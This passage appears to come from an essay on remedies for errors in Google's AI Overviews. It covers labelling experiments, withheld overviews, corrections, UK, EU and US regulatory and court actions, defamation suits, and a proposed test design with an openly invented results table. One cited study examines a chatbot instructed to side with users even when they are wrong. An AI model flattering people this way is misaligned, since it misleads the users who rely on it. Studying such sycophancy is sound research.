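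An AI label seems to change what people think of a text more than what they think about its subject. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. Those people rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in learning more, but their support for the policy did not clearly differ.

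Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a persuasive message from GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. On average the messages moved support by 9.74 points out of 100. The effects of messages labelled as AI-written and messages with no label differed by 0.11 points. Given the margin of error, the label could have reduced the effect by at most about 1.7 points. However, the label credited an "expert" AI model, which is more flattering than most real labels, and older people responded less to messages with this label than to messages credited to a human expert.

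A warning about a specific fault has slightly more effect than a general label. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, but did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right. The experiment may have missed a small benefit, because the margin of error for that last result reaches about 0.2, above the 0.15 that the team had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. Search summaries are also less personal than flattery in a conversation, and may be easier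 to discount.

Some readers take a warning as a reason for confidence. One participant in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. When people rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them, those who saw a banner at the top of AI-written text gave an average rating of 3.11, and those who saw no disclaimer gave 3.12. These ratings give no sign that the banner worked, but they are a weak measure, because people could report being influenced by a disclaimer they never saw.

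None of this helps readers who never see the label, which Discover showed only after a tap. Platforms will also miss some AI-written text. Altay and Gilardi cite fact-checking research in which labelling some false stories made the unlabelled ones seem truer.

### Showing nothing, and correcting later

Google already withholds overviews on some subjects. Li and Aral ran 11,372 searches across seven countries and got an AI answer for 51% of health queries but only 1% of those that mentioned Covid. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that users would hardly mind losing overviews. But when overviews are withheld, readers rely on ordinary results, which can also be wrong, and lose any good overviews on the subject, such as those that debunk the chemtrails theory. A company that withholds answers about one politician and not another will also look biased, whatever its reasons.

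The last remedy is to correct an error and tell the people who saw it. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that a correction should plainly call the claim false, since that had more than three times the effect of an AI label. Some influence would probably remain, as it does after most corrections. Errors in overviews can also return, because a model writes the answer again for later searches. James Keene, whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that this happened to him. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI falsely described him as serving a life sentence, and that it repeated the claim in June 2026, after he had told the company it was wrong. The allegations are unproven. Even a successful fix would reach people who had read the old answer only if Google notified them, and none of these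 experiments tested such notices.

### Regulators and courts

Most regulators are instead trying to give publishers control over whether AI answers use their work. On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI search features and out of the fine-tuning of AI models. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that publishers who opt out keep their place in ordinary search results and that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide. Google must also attribute content accurately and, under the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their work in AI answers. Google has nine months to comply. On June 17 the CMA added a fair-ranking requirement that covers AI Overviews.

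Google argued that it could not feasibly remove content its models had absorbed before a publisher opted out, and that controls for single pages would take the full nine months (PPC Land, *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*). The CMA thought the burden was unlikely to be high because Google had announced in March that it was already working on similar controls.

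The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2025, partly because publishers had no way to keep their content out, according to the Chinese trade site CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, has opened an inquiry into payment for publishers. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that both authorities were still examining Google on November 20, 2026. Radsch, who directs a media center at the Open Markets Institute, argues that letting publishers opt out one at a time will do little to restore their traffic.

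American courts have been kinder to Google on this question. In 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order an opt-out for publishers, writing that there could be "no cure without evidence to support it". In a ruling reported in October 2026, Mehta sided with Google against the education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske, because their claims rested on an "expectation" about traffic and not on an agreement, according to Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*

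These cases are about traffic and competition, and winning them would not necessarily make readers better informed. If careful newspapers opt out of overviews, the model may have to rely on worse pages. The CMA's attribution rule comes closest to protecting readers, but the regulator presents it as a way to build consumer trust, and links can build trust even when they don't support the answer.

Defamation suits deal directly with false statements. In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for overviews that had falsely linked two publishers to scams, because it considered overviews Google's own words (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). Google says it will appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). In July it failed to win dismissal of a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over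 false AI statements (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene's case proceed, and Keene filed the amended complaint on October 14. Such suits give Google a reason to prevent false claims about people and companies, but defamation law doesn't cover misleading overviews on subjects such as raw milk.

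### Testing a remedy

Most experiments on labels and links measured trust, but a remedy should make people's beliefs more accurate. Researchers can test whether it does with the same kind of randomized comparison they use for summaries. They would collect real overviews, some faithful and some with known errors, and show each to some people with the remedy and to others without it. Everyone would then rate how likely each claim is to be true, from 0 to 100.

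The results in the table are invented. The error is the distance from the right answer, which is 100 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The last column assumes that one claim in ten is false.

| What people saw | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overview with no remedy | 70 | 60 | 33.0 |
| Overview with an AI label | 67 | 57 | 35.4 |
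| Overview after a check against its sources | 70 | 45 | 31.5 |

The label reduces belief in false claims, so it would look successful in a study that tested only faulty overviews. But it reduces belief in true claims by the same amount, and because true claims are nine times as common, people end up further from the truth on average. A label that lowers belief equally in all claims helps only if more than half of them are false. To pass, a remedy should bring beliefs about faulty overviews closer to the truth without meaningfully reducing belief in accurate ones.

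Researchers have to decide before the experiment how large a drop is meaningful, or a study that is too small will seem to show that the remedy is harmless. Ibrahim's team set its limit at 0.15 and recruited 700 people per group, close to the 711 the usual rule of thumb gives. A limit of 0.1 would require more than twice as many people.

People in the experiment should also be free to skip the label or ignore the links, as they are at home. Agarwal and Sen have used a browser extension to test designs on real searches, which Li and Aral had written that only search companies could do. Researchers could use a similar extension to add a missing condition to an overview or move the overview down the page, then ask people a few weeks later about the subjects they had searched for.
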